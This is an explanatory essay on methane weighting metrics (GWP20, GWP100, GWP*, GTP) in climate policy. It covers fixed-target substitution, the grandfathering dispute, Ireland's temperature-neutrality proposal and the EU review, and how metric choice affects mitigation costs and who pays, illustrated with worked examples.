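People usually support GWP20 because they want more methane cuts. Hausfather objects that a higher weight for methane can have the opposite effect under a fixed CO2-equivalent target, because an emitter can then use each tonne of methane cut to avoid a larger cut in CO2.

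Suppose a country must cut one billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year and can cut 10 million tonnes of methane. Under GWP100, that methane covers 298 million tonnes of the target, so the country must also cut 702 million tonnes of CO2. Under GWP20, the same methane covers 825 million tonnes, leaving 175 million tonnes of CO2 to cut. The first two rows below show the cooling in each case, based on the cooling per tonne from Hausfather's runs. As before, 1 is the cooling from a cut of one billion tonnes of CO2.

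| Weight | Methane cut (million tonnes) | CO2 cut (million tonnes) | Cooling in 2050 | Cooling in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.8 | 10 | 702 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| 82.5 | 10 | 175 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 29.8 | 2 | 940 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

The planet is warmer at both dates with the higher weight. A supporter of GWP20 would reply that a higher weight would lead the country to cut more methane, since each tonne would count for more. In the last row, the country finds only 2 million tonnes of methane cuts worthwhile under GWP100. If switching to GWP20 raised that to 10 million, there would be slightly more cooling in 2050 but still far less in 2100.

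The effect on warming in 2050 therefore depends on how many extra methane cuts a higher weight on methane brings. Sarofim and Giordano note that in many economic models, methane cuts are either cheap, such as fixing gas leaks, or expensive, such as reducing methane from livestock, with few in between. Emitters in those models make the cheap cuts under either weight and hardly any of the expensive ones, so a higher weight mostly reduces CO2 cuts. But the models may leave out obstacles other than cost, such as a gas company not bothering to look for leaks that would be cheap to fix.

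The kind of target matters too. Governments often promise a percentage cut from a past year, and a higher methane weight raises that year's total as well. If C and M are the CO2 and methane emitted in that year, p is the promised percentage, m is the amount of methane cut and w is its weight, then:

CO2 cut still needed = p × C + w × (p × M − m)

If methane falls by exactly the promised percentage, the term in brackets is zero and the weight makes no difference. A higher weight reduces the required CO2 cut if methane falls by more than that, and increases it if methane falls by less. Hausfather's example was New York's target of cutting emissions 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. Since the state calculated its 1990 total with the same weight, the 20-year value would have reduced the required CO2 cut only if methane fell by more than 40%.

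A net-zero target is the extreme case, because p is then 100% and no country can eliminate all its methane. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Emission Equivalence Metrics* (2026), reaching net zero would take far more CO2 removal under GWP20 than under GWP100. For example, a dairy farm that emits 150 tonnes of methane a year would need 4,200 tonnes of CO2 removal to offset it under GWP100 and 12,600 under GWP20. The extra removal would in theory cool the planet faster after the peak, but the institute reports that experts suggest needing so much may make net zero harder to reach in the same time.

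Companies that buy methane cuts to offset their own CO2 have a fixed amount to cover, so Hausfather's objection applies fully to them. In *Super pollutants are trendy, but we should be careful* (The Climate Brink, November 2025), he modelled a company that emits a million tonnes of CO2 and pays for a one-off cut of 29,400 tonnes of methane. In his model, the planet cools at first but ends up warmer than if the company had done neither. With a 20-year weight of 84, the company would need to pay for only about 11,900 tonnes. He would accept methane cuts as a temporary offset if the company set aside money at the start for permanent CO2 removal.

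### When there is no fixed total

The objection doesn't apply to someone choosing between two fuels. A higher methane weight makes a leaky gas supply look worse, as in Howarth's comparison of LNG with coal, without allowing anyone to emit more CO2. The objection also doesn't apply to a charge on emissions, because a higher weight raises the charge on leaked methane and leaves the charge on CO2 unchanged.

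A higher weight can also bring more emitters under a rule. New York's reporting programme generally covers sites that emit at least 10,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. The Rockefeller Institute's dairy farm also emits 3,000 tonnes of CO2, which brings its total to 15,600 tonnes under GWP20 and 7,200 under GWP100. It would have to report only if the programme used GWP20.

Until May 2026, New York used the same weight for its overall targets and for judging gas projects. It then switched to GWP100 and stopped counting methane that leaks in other states when companies produce gas for New York. Columbia Law School expects these changes to make proposed pipelines and gas plants look cleaner, more because of the uncounted leaks than the new weight. The changes also make the state's progress look better. Its emissions fell by 14.8% between 1990 and 2023 under the old rules, but by 24% under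 the UN method, which the new rules resemble.

Governor Hochul said looser targets and accounting would save households money. Raimundo Atal, an economist at New York University, told Mehta (2026), in *Why NY's Flagship Climate Law Is On The Rocks*, that the accounting change might not. It brings the state closer to its targets on paper, but it also makes each methane cut count for less, and some of those cuts may be among the cheapest available. Atal could not tell which effect was larger because the state had published its cost estimates by sector rather than by gas.

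### Thresholds, duration and the peak

In their April 2026 reply, Howarth and Jacobson relied on the risk that near-term warming will leave the land and oceans absorbing less CO2, and said that the precautionary principle calls for slowing the warming as quickly as possible. They did not dispute the model runs or discuss how methane cuts might replace CO2 cuts.

Hausfather had already given two answers to arguments of this kind in The Climate Brink. The first was that most tipping points are not sudden switches, and that how long the planet stays above a given temperature is critical. Cooling from a methane cut that replaces a CO2 cut is temporary, so it would help only if something else later kept the temperature down. The second was that the risk depends on the peak temperature, which comes in the second half of the century even in ambitious scenarios. By then, most of the cooling from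 a methane cut made today would be gone.

If the planet is going to warm well past a threshold, cutting methane first only delays the crossing. The delay could still be useful, because people would have longer to prepare and damage would have less time to build up. If the threshold is close to the eventual peak, the height of the peak is what matters, and if that peak is 50 years away, even GWP100 gives methane too much weight.

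Howarth and Jacobson's argument is stronger if damage depends on how fast the planet warms, or if warming peaks soon. Sarofim and Giordano tested the first possibility by adding damage from the rate of warming to their calculation. With fairly high future emissions, this raised methane's weight by only 2.4%. With very low emissions, it raised the weight by 53% and shortened the horizon that matches a 3% discount rate from 94 years to 54. They had little research to help them estimate how much damage fast warming does.

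The year of peak warming matters in the same way. The 24-year horizon that Abernethy and Jackson recommend assumes a peak in 2045 and involves no discounting. They reason that methane deserves a higher weight the more feasible rapid action is. If governments could only hope to stay below 4°C, a short horizon would send money to methane cuts that would do little to lower peak warming. A short horizon therefore suits a world that is about to stop warming, although supporters of GWP20 often justify it by saying that the world has acted too slowly.

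### Evidence and ethics

Climate scientists could settle some of this. Better observations of forests, soils and oceans would show whether they are absorbing a smaller share of CO2 and how much of any change warming has caused. The likely year of the peak will also become clearer as governments act or fail to act. Economists could study what happened to methane and CO2 cuts in places that changed the weight, although New York's switch will be hard to interpret because the state changed several rules at once.

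Evidence cannot settle how much a harm in 2100 should count compared with the same harm today. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes this point about the social cost of carbon, and it applies equally to GWPs. Publishing the 20-year and 100-year totals together would make this judgement easier to see, but Abernethy and Jackson object that someone would still have to choose between the totals.

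Governments make similar judgements when they set discount rates for other policies, so critics can check the choice of horizon against those rates. For years after 2003, American agencies used rates of 3% and 7% to assess regulations, and Britain and France use rates that decline over time. The higher American rate, 7%, corresponds to a horizon of 38 years, at which methane's weight is about 55. An official who uses such rates for roads and power stations can still defend a weight of 80, but would need a separate reason, such as a threshold that the world can still avoid crossing.

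Defenders of GWP100 also have trouble being consistent. Hausfather prefers it to GWP20 because it discounts the future less, but someone who objected to any discounting of future people's welfare would want a metric that discounts the future even less. In Schmalensee's formula, a discount rate only half a percentage point above the growth rate of damage gives methane a weight of 16. The best ethical argument for giving near-term warming more weight is that people in the 2040s will probably be poorer than people in 2100, so the same dollar loss would hurt them more.

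## Whose past emissions set the starting point?

The time horizon determines how much later years count, but GWP* also takes earlier years into account, because a country's figure depends on how much methane it was emitting 20 years ago. A country that has long emitted a lot gets a low figure if its emissions stay steady, while a country that used to emit little gets a high figure if its emissions rise to the same level. Critics call this grandfathering, which means giving the largest past emitters a larger future allowance. The scientists who developed GWP* answer that it only measures warming, and that governments can share out the cuts however they like.

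### Two countries with the same emissions

Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and emit one million tonnes of methane a year. One has done so for 60 years. The other emitted no methane until 10 years ago. In millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent, their emissions are:

| | Long-established source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| GWP100, this year | 28 | 28 |
| GWP*, this year | 7.8 | 127 |
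| GWP*, total since emissions began | 2,850 | 1,270 |

Each country emits 2.8 tonnes per person under GWP100, but under the current version of GWP*, the established country emits 0.8 tonnes and the newcomer 12.7.

Both GWP* rows describe the warming reasonably well. Which country looks worse depends on when the counting starts. The newcomer is adding about 16 times as much warming this year, but the established country has caused more than twice as much in total. If neither changes its emissions, the newcomer's yearly figure will also drop to 7.8 million tonnes in ten years.

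### Rogelj and Schleussner's objection

In *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, Rogelj and Schleussner (2019) accepted that GWP* works well for the world as a whole, but objected to using it for single countries because it then compares each country's emissions with its own past emissions. They argued that this gives heavy emitters a right to keep emitting similar shares, and penalizes poorer countries with low emissions for raising them, even to meet basic needs.

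They calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 by both methods, using the 2018 version of GWP*. The figures are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent:

| | GWP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Fiji | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| European Union (28 members) | 1.0 | −2.2 |
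| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Australia drops from third place to joint last with the European Union, despite emitting nearly five times as much methane per person. Brazil, China and Senegal move up because their emissions had grown. India and Fiji also get lower figures under GWP*, and Russia is near the top either way, so the table does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

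Rogelj and Schleussner then kept the formula but replaced each country's own past with other baselines. With a GWP100 of 28, their version comes to:

CO2-equivalent = 140 × (methane now − baseline)

The 140 comes from the 2018 version of GWP*. The next table applies their five baselines to the two imaginary countries, with results in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It assumes that world methane emissions are steady and that an equal share for 10 million people would be 500,000 tonnes.

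| Baseline | Established source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own emissions 20 years ago | 0 | 140 |
| An equal share per person of current world emissions | 70 | 70 |
| An equal share after a 10% world cut, roughly enough to stop further warming from methane | 77 | 77 |
| An equal share after a 50% world cut, in line with strict 1.5°C scenarios | 105 | 105 |
| Zero | 140 | 140 |

Only the first baseline assigns the two countries different amounts. Each of the others assigns both countries the same amount, but that amount differs by a factor of two between baselines.

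The range is wider for real countries. Rogelj and Schleussner found that the choice of baseline could change a country's apparent methane emissions more than tenfold. New Zealand's came to 0.9 tonnes per person when measured against its own past emissions, and to more than 40 tonnes, five times its CO2 emissions per person, when measured against zero.

The reported difference of up to 40 times is that large partly because 0.9 is so close to zero. For 2016, one year later, the same method gives New Zealand a negative figure, so there is no meaningful ratio. The zero baseline also works only for a limited period. Attributing 140 million tonnes a year to a country for 20 years accounts once for all the warming from its steady methane. Continuing after that would count the same warming again.

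### Trading between countries that count differently

Rogelj and Schleussner also worried about letting governments choose their own method. In the example, the established country would choose GWP* and report 7.8 million tonnes, while the newcomer would choose GWP100 and report 28 million. Together they would report about 36 million tonnes, compared with 56 million if both used GWP100 and 135 million if both used GWP*.

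Trading would make this worse, because a country with shrinking methane emissions could sell its negative total. Suppose the established country cuts its methane by 10% over 20 years, which counts as −4.8 million tonnes under GWP*. It sells that amount as credits to a country with a GWP100 target, which then emits 4.8 million tonnes more CO2. Under GWP*, the extra CO2 cancels out the methane cut, so the world loses the cooling the cut would have brought.

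Rogelj and Schleussner calculated that if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would gain an apparent CO2 allowance of about 2.5 times its 2015 CO2 emissions. They concluded that governments should use GWP* only for global totals, and that a tonne of a given gas should count the same in every country.

### The reply from the designers of GWP*

Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, replied that the objection would apply to any accurate account of warming, because any such account has to distinguish a growing source of methane from a steady one. The sustained GTP and the combined GTP also make this distinction.

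They also argued that the choice of metric need not determine what each country must do. A government could accept the GWP* figures and still require the established country to cut its emissions far below zero. In their view, GWP* makes it easier to discuss historical responsibility for methane. The example supports them, because the total of 2,850 million tonnes reflects a responsibility for past emissions that the yearly GWP100 figures do not show.

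A country that burned coal for a century and then reaches net-zero CO2 has stopped adding warming but has not undone the warming it caused. Critics of GWP* accept this for coal, yet they object when a dairy country holds its methane warming steady. Cain and colleagues called it a value judgement to describe warming as "avoidable" when a country fails to cut methane but not when it fails to remove CO2 from the air.

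The reply also corrected some of the arithmetic. Rogelj and Schleussner had written that shortening the comparison period from 20 years to one would make the zero-baseline figures 20 times higher. Cain and colleagues pointed out that a shorter period only spreads the same total over fewer years. They added that GWP100 is not needed to show that New Zealanders emit a lot of methane. The 8.3 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person can be stated directly as about 300 kilograms of methane.

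### What is still in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the physics, and members of both later signed the 2022 statement by Allen and colleagues asking for separate figures for short-lived gases. They disagree about what would happen in practice. A number cannot assign a duty by itself, but governments have already attached duties to the numbers by promising percentage cuts and net zero. If they switched to GWP* without rewording those promises, each country's past methane emissions would set its allowance, and nobody would have defended that choice. Grandfathering is therefore a convincing objection to putting GWP* into existing targets, but a weak objection to using it to estimate warming.

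The comparison with CO2 is harder to resolve. A herd of constant size takes up part of the warming that a temperature limit allows, and its owners could free that part for others by keeping fewer animals. Past CO2 emissions also take up part of it, but a country can free that part only by removing CO2 from the air. People who base duties on what countries can still change will ask more of methane emitters, while those who base them on the warming a country has caused will ask just as much of countries that burned coal in the past.

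Starting from equal shares per person is no more neutral than starting from a country's own past emissions. Methane is still counted in the country where the cows live, although people elsewhere eat much of the beef and butter from New Zealand and Ireland. Dooley, Caney and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, call the sharing of effort "irreducibly normative" and criticise influential studies that present their indicators as value-neutral.

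### How the metric changes "net zero"

The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century, but it does not specify how to weight the different gases. Schleussner, Nauels and colleagues (2019), in *Inconsistencies when applying novel metrics for emissions accounting to the Paris agreement*, used a simple climate model to find out how much the choice of weighting would matter.

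The study first used a standard scenario with deep cuts in all gases. For the same emissions, the world reached net zero about 35 years earlier under GWP* than under GWP100. The study then varied how fast CO2 and methane fell. Pathways that reached net zero around 2050 peaked at close to 1.5°C of warming under GWP100, but at around 1.8°C under GWP*. Some pathways that reached net zero before 2100 under GWP* exceeded 2°C, while none exceeded it significantly under GWP100.

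The world could even reach net zero under GWP* while still emitting a lot of CO2. Suppose people emit 350 million tonnes of methane a year and halve that within 20 years. In the last of those years, the current formula counts the methane as −19.5 billion tonnes of CO2, so the world could emit 19.5 billion tonnes of CO2, half the 2023 amount from fossil fuels and industry, and report net zero. Under GWP100, the remaining methane would count as 4.9 billion tonnes of CO2, so people would have to end all net CO2 emissions and then remove another 4.9 billion tonnes from the air.

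If methane then stayed at the lower level, the negative figure would disappear within 20 years and the total would rise far above zero. The loophole exists partly because the Paris Agreement does not require the balance to last. Requiring countries to stay at net zero would close most of it, but temperatures would then only level off, whereas under GWP100 they would fall.

Schleussner and colleagues read the agreement as assuming GWP100, because the science behind it used that metric. Cain and colleagues disagree, noting that governments adopted GWP100 in 2018 for reporting emissions, not for setting targets. The legal argument matters less than it seems, because Schleussner and colleagues would accept another metric if governments rewrote the emissions goal to match.

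### Ireland's "temperature neutrality"

Irish law requires a "climate-neutral" economy by 2050. In December 2024, the country's independent Climate Change Advisory Council proposed limiting emissions to 160 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2031–2035, and provisionally to 120 million in 2036–2040. According to a policy briefing from University College Cork, the Council had interpreted climate neutrality as "temperature neutrality", meaning no additional warming.

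The Council did this partly to reduce disruption from the 2050 commitment, according to The Irish Times' *Climate scientists criticise Ireland over new ‘temperature neutrality’ proposal* (2025). The Department of Agriculture reportedly favoured the idea, but the Government had not adopted it by August 2025. That month, a group of climate scientists accused the Council of choosing a definition that gave Irish farming a competitive advantage, RTÉ reported.

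Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2025), in *National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy*, modelled the warming Ireland would cause under several policies. They found that Ireland's farm methane per person in 2020 was 6.3 times an equal global share. Under the Council's plan, it would still be more than six times the equal share in 2050.

J. Wheatley defended the plan in a published comment, arguing that what matters is Ireland's share of the EU's warming, not its share of emissions. In this analysis, Ireland's methane would fall by 41%, compared with 24% for the EU as a whole. In *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*, Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026) answered that Irish farm methane had risen by about 13% since 1990, while the EU's had fallen by over 20%. Even after the 41% cut, Ireland would emit 67.5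 kilograms of methane per person from farming and land use, compared with 12.2 in the rest of the EU.

They also described a "race to the bottom". The Council's calculation assumes that other countries will cut methane steeply. Others could make up the difference if Ireland alone aims for no additional warming, but if many countries do the same, nobody makes the steep cuts that each was counting on. EU law is another obstacle, because it requires Ireland to cut its actual emissions by 42% between 2005 and 2030, whatever the effect on temperature.

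Wheatley treated fair shares as a separate, normative matter, and the critics do want more than better accounting. They argue that rich exporters are taking up room that poorer countries need to produce food, and they report that only 0.3% of Ireland's exports of animal products reach low-income countries short of food. They suggest separate targets for methane and CO2, with GWP100 for the accounts, and do not insist on net zero for all gases together. Ireland's climate department helped fund their work, and two of them had advised the Council on its carbon budgets.

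### The EU review

Ireland's governing parties have promised to seek a "reclassification" of farm methane in EU and international accounting, according to a Greenpeace briefing (2025). Ireland also holds the EU presidency for the second half of 2026, when members are negotiating emissions cuts for 2040, as The Irish Times reports in *Ireland’s commitment to EU climate action under scrutiny during presidency of bloc* (2026).

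On 8 September 2026, the EU's agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, confirmed in Dublin that the EU was considering the change. NewsIreland.EU's *EU to review livestock methane amid Irish pressure* (2026) reports that officials were to discuss it on 16 September, and that Hansen promised to follow the scientific evidence but would not predict the outcome. Ireland's agriculture minister, Martin Heydon, said his country already treats biogenic methane differently in its climate targets. The Commission has promised a report on livestock emissions by the end of the year.

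"Reclassification" could mean listing farm methane separately, which researchers on both sides have asked for, or counting it for less. Where methane comes from changes its GWP100 by only about 10%, so there is little scientific support for giving it a lower weight on that basis. The case for leniency depends on whether a source is steady, so it would apply equally to a herd of constant size and a gas pipeline that has leaked at the same rate for 40 years.

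By the same reasoning, farmers could call a herd climate neutral once its methane has fallen by a little over 6% in 20 years, because its GWP* total is then zero. The claim would be true only in the sense that the herd was adding no further warming, since its emissions would still be keeping the planet warmer than it would otherwise be.

### Greenpeace's report on the ten largest exporters

Greenpeace commissioned the think tank Cerulogy to calculate the effect of the ten largest meat and dairy exporters all reporting their livestock methane with GWP*. It published the results on 29 October 2026, shortly before the annual UN climate conference. Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) says that these countries could report a 30% reduction in methane after cutting it by 0.6% between 2020 and 2030. If they actually cut their methane by 30%,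 they could report −898 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2030 under GWP*, compared with 640 million under GWP100. Greenpeace calls the 1,538 million tonne difference hidden emissions, and puts the total for the decade at 10 billion tonnes.

The arithmetic appears sound. The current GWP* formula gives −898 million tonnes if the ten countries' livestock methane was about 893 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2010, close to the 914 million that Greenpeace's figures imply for 2020. With a cut of only 0.6%, they would report about 320 million tonnes in 2030. The advertised 30% would then mean that their herds were adding warming 30% more slowly than in 2020, not that they were emitting 30% less methane.

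But Greenpeace goes too far in treating the GWP100 figure as "atmospheric reality". It says the countries could claim the −898 million tonnes "without making any real change", even though they would have cut their methane by 30% and the warming from their herds would be falling. It also says New Zealand has already adopted this way of measuring emissions, but the country adopted only the aim of no additional warming and still uses GWP100 in its accounts.

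Both sides have interests in the outcome. Greenpeace campaigns for smaller herds and paid for the modelling. Federated Farmers, Beef and Lamb, and DairyNZ, which Greenpeace accuses of rewriting New Zealand's climate policy, represent farmers who would bear the cost of deeper cuts. Interests are less obvious among the scientists, though Schleussner's funding for the 2019 fairness paper came partly from a German government project for small island states and the least developed countries. Two of the seven scientists who replied to the paper worked in New Zealand.

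Greenpeace's more serious warning is that governments might use a negative total to justify other emissions. Australia, for example, could report −76 million tonnes from its livestock and then emit as much as 20 coal-fired power stations do in a year. Lower methane emissions would cause real cooling, but the extra CO2 would cancel it out and would stay in the air even if the herds later grew back.

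## What a change of weight does to total cost and to who pays

The disputes over time horizons and baselines make little difference to the world's overall cuts and their cost, but they can matter far more for a single country. Economists who model the cheapest way to limit warming mostly find that using GWP100 instead of an ideal weight adds a few per cent to the total cost. A different weight can, however, double one country's share of a joint total.

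### How a wrong weight wastes money

A weight determines how much an emitter will pay to avoid a tonne of methane. If CO2 costs $50 a tonne and methane's weight is 28, any methane cut that costs less than $1,400 a tonne (28 × $50) is worth making. Suppose a weight of 40 would meet the climate goal at the lowest cost. Methane cuts costing up to $2,000 a tonne would then be worth making, but emitters using a weight of 28 skip those between $1,400 and $2,000. To meet the goal, someone has to cut 40 tonnes of CO2 for each skipped tonne of methane, at a cost of about $2,000. This wastes at most $600 per skipped tonne. Cuts that cost less than $1,400 or more than $2,000 cause no waste, because emitters make the same decision about them under either weight.

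The amount of money wasted grows faster than the error in the weight. With a weight of 5, emitters skip every methane cut that costs between $250 and $2,000 a tonne, which wastes up to $1,750 a tonne. A weight of 5 is about three times as far from the ideal as 28 is, but it leads to about eight and a half times as much waste if the possible cuts are spread evenly over the range of costs.

According to the UNFCCC, IPCC authors at the 2023 workshop for climate negotiators gave two reasons why GWP100 comes close to the cheapest result. First, for the next few decades, its value is of the same order as the weights calculated from a temperature limit of 2°C or lower. Second, few methane cuts have middling costs, as Sarofim and Giordano also noted.

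### The size of the penalty

*Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* estimates the penalty with a simple model of the world economy and climate. The researchers first used the model to find the cheapest combination of cuts in CO2, methane and nitrous oxide that meets a temperature goal. They then ran it again, requiring the last tonne of methane cut each year to cost 28 times as much as the last tonne of CO2 cut, with a similar rule for nitrous oxide. The penalty is the resulting increase in total cost up to 2200, with future costs discounted at 4% a year.

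When the temperature never exceeded 2°C, GWP100 added 1.4% to the total cost. This figure ranged from 0.6 to 2.5% depending on the discount rate, the climate's sensitivity and the costs of cutting each gas. The added cost was larger when the temperature overshot the goal and came back down later. If the world had until 2150 to return to 1.5°C, GWP100 added 4.0%, with a range of 2.5 to 5.5%.

Other fixed weights raised costs more. GWP20 cost more than GWP100 on every path, and added 10.9% on the path that returns to 1.5°C by 2150. The 100-year GTP added more than 10% on every path, except in some runs with a 2% discount rate. This metric gives methane so little weight that the model has to compensate with expensive CO2 cuts.

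Overshoot raises the penalty because it makes the ideal weight change more. On the path that stays below 2°C, the ideal weight starts below 28, exceeds that after 2040 and rises until the temperature levels off in 2063. It then stays near methane's 50-year GWP. On the overshoot paths, the ideal weight rises later and further. It exceeds GWP20 shortly before the temperature returns to the goal, because cutting methane is the quickest way to bring the temperature down. The ideal weight drops abruptly once the temperature is back at the goal. Even the best fixed weight leaves a penalty of about 4% on these paths.

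In the model, the ideal weight depended mainly on the year the temperature finally settled at the goal, and not at all on the year it peaked. The time horizon in dynamic GTP usually ends in the peak year, as do the horizons that Abernethy and Jackson recommend. If the world overshoots its goal, the model's results suggest that these horizons end in the wrong year.

Governments could avoid part of the penalty by changing the weight occasionally. On the path that returns to 1.5°C by 2150, the penalty fell from 4.0% to 2.3% if they could switch between the 100-, 50- and 20-year GWPs, and to 0.46% if they could choose from six horizons. In nearly all the runs, GWP100 was the best of the three to begin with. The researchers therefore recommend keeping it for now and reconsidering it at the global stocktakes, held every five years.

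### Where the models disagree

In *Implications of alternative metrics for global mitigation costs and greenhouse gas emissions*, Reisinger, Havlik and colleagues (2013) compared the weights in a more detailed model, MESSAGE. Over the century, the world paid 5 to 20% more with a fixed 100-year GTP than with GWP100, and about 5% less with a GTP that counted down to 2100. Changing the assumptions about how far farmers could cut their emissions made a bigger difference than changing the weight, and changing the climate goal made a much bigger one. Reisinger and colleagues disclose that New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries helped fund the work. They found that a low methane weight costs the world more, though New Zealand's farmers would gain from it.

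*How climate metrics affect global mitigation strategies and costs* (Harmsen, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) compares four models to find out which results depend on the choice of model. Each model calculates a low-cost way to meet the same limit on forcing in 2100, which corresponds to about 2°C of warming. The table shows how the total cost differs from the cost under the original Kyoto weight of 21.

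| Methane's weight | IMAGE | MERGE-ETL | MESSAGE | REMIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (GWP100, 2007 value) | −1.2% | +0.3% | −1.9% | +0.1% |
| 72 (GWP20, 2007 value) | −2.2% | +2.0% | +0.9% | +1.4% |
| 0.4 (fixed 100-year GTP) | +89.6% | +7.3% | +13.7% | +20.6% |
| 0.8 in 2010, rising to 102 in 2100 (dynamic GTP) | +5.3% | −0.1% | −4.7% | +1.2% |

Raising methane's weight from 21 to 72 changed the cost by at most about 2%. In REMIND, methane emissions from 2060 onwards were almost the same under every weight except the fixed GTP, because emitters had already made all the methane cuts the model allows.

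The value of 0.4 in the third row comes from an early, very simple calculation, and the IPCC's 2013 value for the same metric is ten times as high. Harmsen and colleagues expect that the higher value would increase cost by less. At a weight of 0.4, methane almost drops out of the agreement, so the row mostly shows the cost of ignoring methane. Similarly, in research the IPCC cited in 2007, cutting only CO2 added far more to the cost than using GWPs instead of ideal weights did. Most of the saving comes from including the other gases at any reasonable weight.

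The evidence that dynamic GTP saves money is weaker than the theory suggests. The saving of nearly 5% appears only in MESSAGE, the model that Reisinger and colleagues had also used. In IMAGE, investors respond to methane's current weight without foreseeing future weights, and methane cuts can grow only slowly from year to year. By the time methane's weight rises, it is too late to make all the worthwhile cuts. GWP20 does best in that model because it leads emitters to start cutting methane early.

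GWP20 added 10.9% in one of the runs described above but hardly anything in these four models. One likely reason is that the first study removed the upper limits on methane cuts when it calculated penalties. A high weight could then push emitters into very expensive cuts that the other models rule out. The two studies also used different climate goals and measured the change from different starting points.

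All of these results assume a single worldwide carbon market, which does not exist. They also count only the cost of cutting emissions and leave out any benefit from keeping the 2040s cooler. Supporters of GWP20 could fairly say that its extra cost brings some benefit, although in Harmsen and colleagues' runs, switching between GWPs changed the century's peak temperature by no more than 0.04°C.

### Two countries under three weights

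A small change in the world's total cost can come with a large change in who pays it. Suppose country A emits 70 million tonnes of CO2 and 1 million tonnes of methane a year, mostly from industry. Country B has more cattle and emits 20 million tonnes of CO2 and 3 million tonnes of methane. The table gives their totals in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| Methane's weight | A's total | B's total | B's share of the joint total |
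|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (about the 100-year GTP) | 75 | 35 | 32% |
| 28 (GWP100) | 98 | 104 | 51% |
| 81 (GWP20) | 151 | 263 | 64% |

For any weight w, B's share is (20 + 3w) ÷ (90 + 4w). When w is 0, B's share is 22%, its share of the CO2. As w rises, B's share approaches 75%, its share of the methane.

Suppose the two countries agree to split the cost of cutting emissions in proportion to these totals, and the cuts would cost $10 billion with an ideal weight. If GWP100 adds 1.4 to 4%, as in the first study, the cost rises to $10.1–10.4 billion, of which B pays about $5.3 billion. A weight of 5 might raise the cost to $11 billion, but B would pay only $3.5 billion. B would therefore save about $1.8 billion by insisting on a weight that makes the whole programme more expensive, while A's payment would rise from about $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

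Real agreements rarely split costs so neatly, but the conflict of interest still exists. IPCC authors told the 2023 workshop that GWP100 is cheaper for the world than the 100-year GTP, but that some countries and industries may pay more under it. In its 2022 report, the IPCC had given the example of New Zealand's farmers and said that the choice of weight is therefore a question of fairness as well as cost. It added that researchers had not yet developed a consistent way to judge weights by a wider set of fairness principles.

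The weight can change how much an emitter owes without changing what the emitter should do. *Impact of greenhouse gas metrics on the quantification of agricultural emissions* (Reisinger and Ledgard, 2013) found that the weight hardly affected which measures were most cost-effective on each of the New Zealand farms studied. If farmers had to pay for their emissions, the weight would mainly determine how much they owed.

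### Percentage targets and tonnage targets

Under a percentage target, the weight matters only if methane falls by more or less than the promised percentage. Suppose A and B both promise to cut their totals by 20%, but each manages to cut methane by only 10%. Each has to make up the difference with CO2:

| Methane's weight | CO2 cut that A needs | CO2 cut that B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 28% |
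| 28 | 24% | 62% |
| 81 | 32% | 142% |

With a weight of 81, B would break its promise even if it stopped emitting CO2, unless it removed more CO2 from the air or bought credits from A. If B had a cheap way to cut methane by 30%, it would instead favor a higher weight. Even with a weight of 28, B could then increase its CO2 emissions by 4.4 million tonnes and still keep its promise. B's best weight therefore depends on how easily its farmers can cut methane, which its government may know better than the other negotiators do.

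The weight also changes the date of net zero. The IPCC calculated when the same emissions in four scenarios would reach net zero under different weights. The date came 12 to 18 years earlier under the 100-year GTP than under GWP100. It came more than 20 years later under GWP20, and three of the four scenarios did not reach net zero by 2100. Updating GWP100 from one IPCC report to another shifted the date by up to 10 years.

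A tonnage target is a fixed number of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Suppose A and B write their 20% cuts into a treaty as tonnage targets, using a weight of 28, so that A may emit 78.4 million tonnes and B 83.2 million. If officials later change the weight to 81 without recalculating the targets, A has to cut its total by 48% and B by 68%.

If they lower the weight to 5 instead, both countries meet their limits without cutting emissions. B's total falls to 35 million tonnes, 48 million below its limit. If the treaty allows trading, B can sell the difference, and the buyer can emit 48 million tonnes more CO2 even though B has cut nothing. Anyone who changes the weight in an agreement with tonnage limits therefore has to recalculate the limits at the same time.

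### Brazil's two totals

Brazil's position resembles B's, since it has one of the world's largest cattle herds. By its own count, its farm emissions in 2020 were 554 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under GWP100 and 198 million under the 100-year GTP, or 64% less. The IPCC's 2013 values for methane are 28 under GWP100 and 4 under the 100-year GTP, so farm emissions of about 15 million tonnes of methane would account for a difference of that size.

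In the UN talks, Brazil has argued that GTP is better than GWP because it measures temperature, which the climate goals limit. Brazil also argues that GWP exaggerates the importance of short-lived gases and so leads governments to make the wrong cuts. The argument about temperature has scientific support, since the designers of GTP also wanted a metric that matched temperature goals.

The argument does not support the 100-year version that Brazil uses, because that version matches neither of the Paris temperature goals. A dynamic GTP could match one of them, but Brazil's weighted farm emissions would then rise every year even if its herds did not grow. In the cost studies, the fixed 100-year GTP was among the most expensive weights for the world as a whole.

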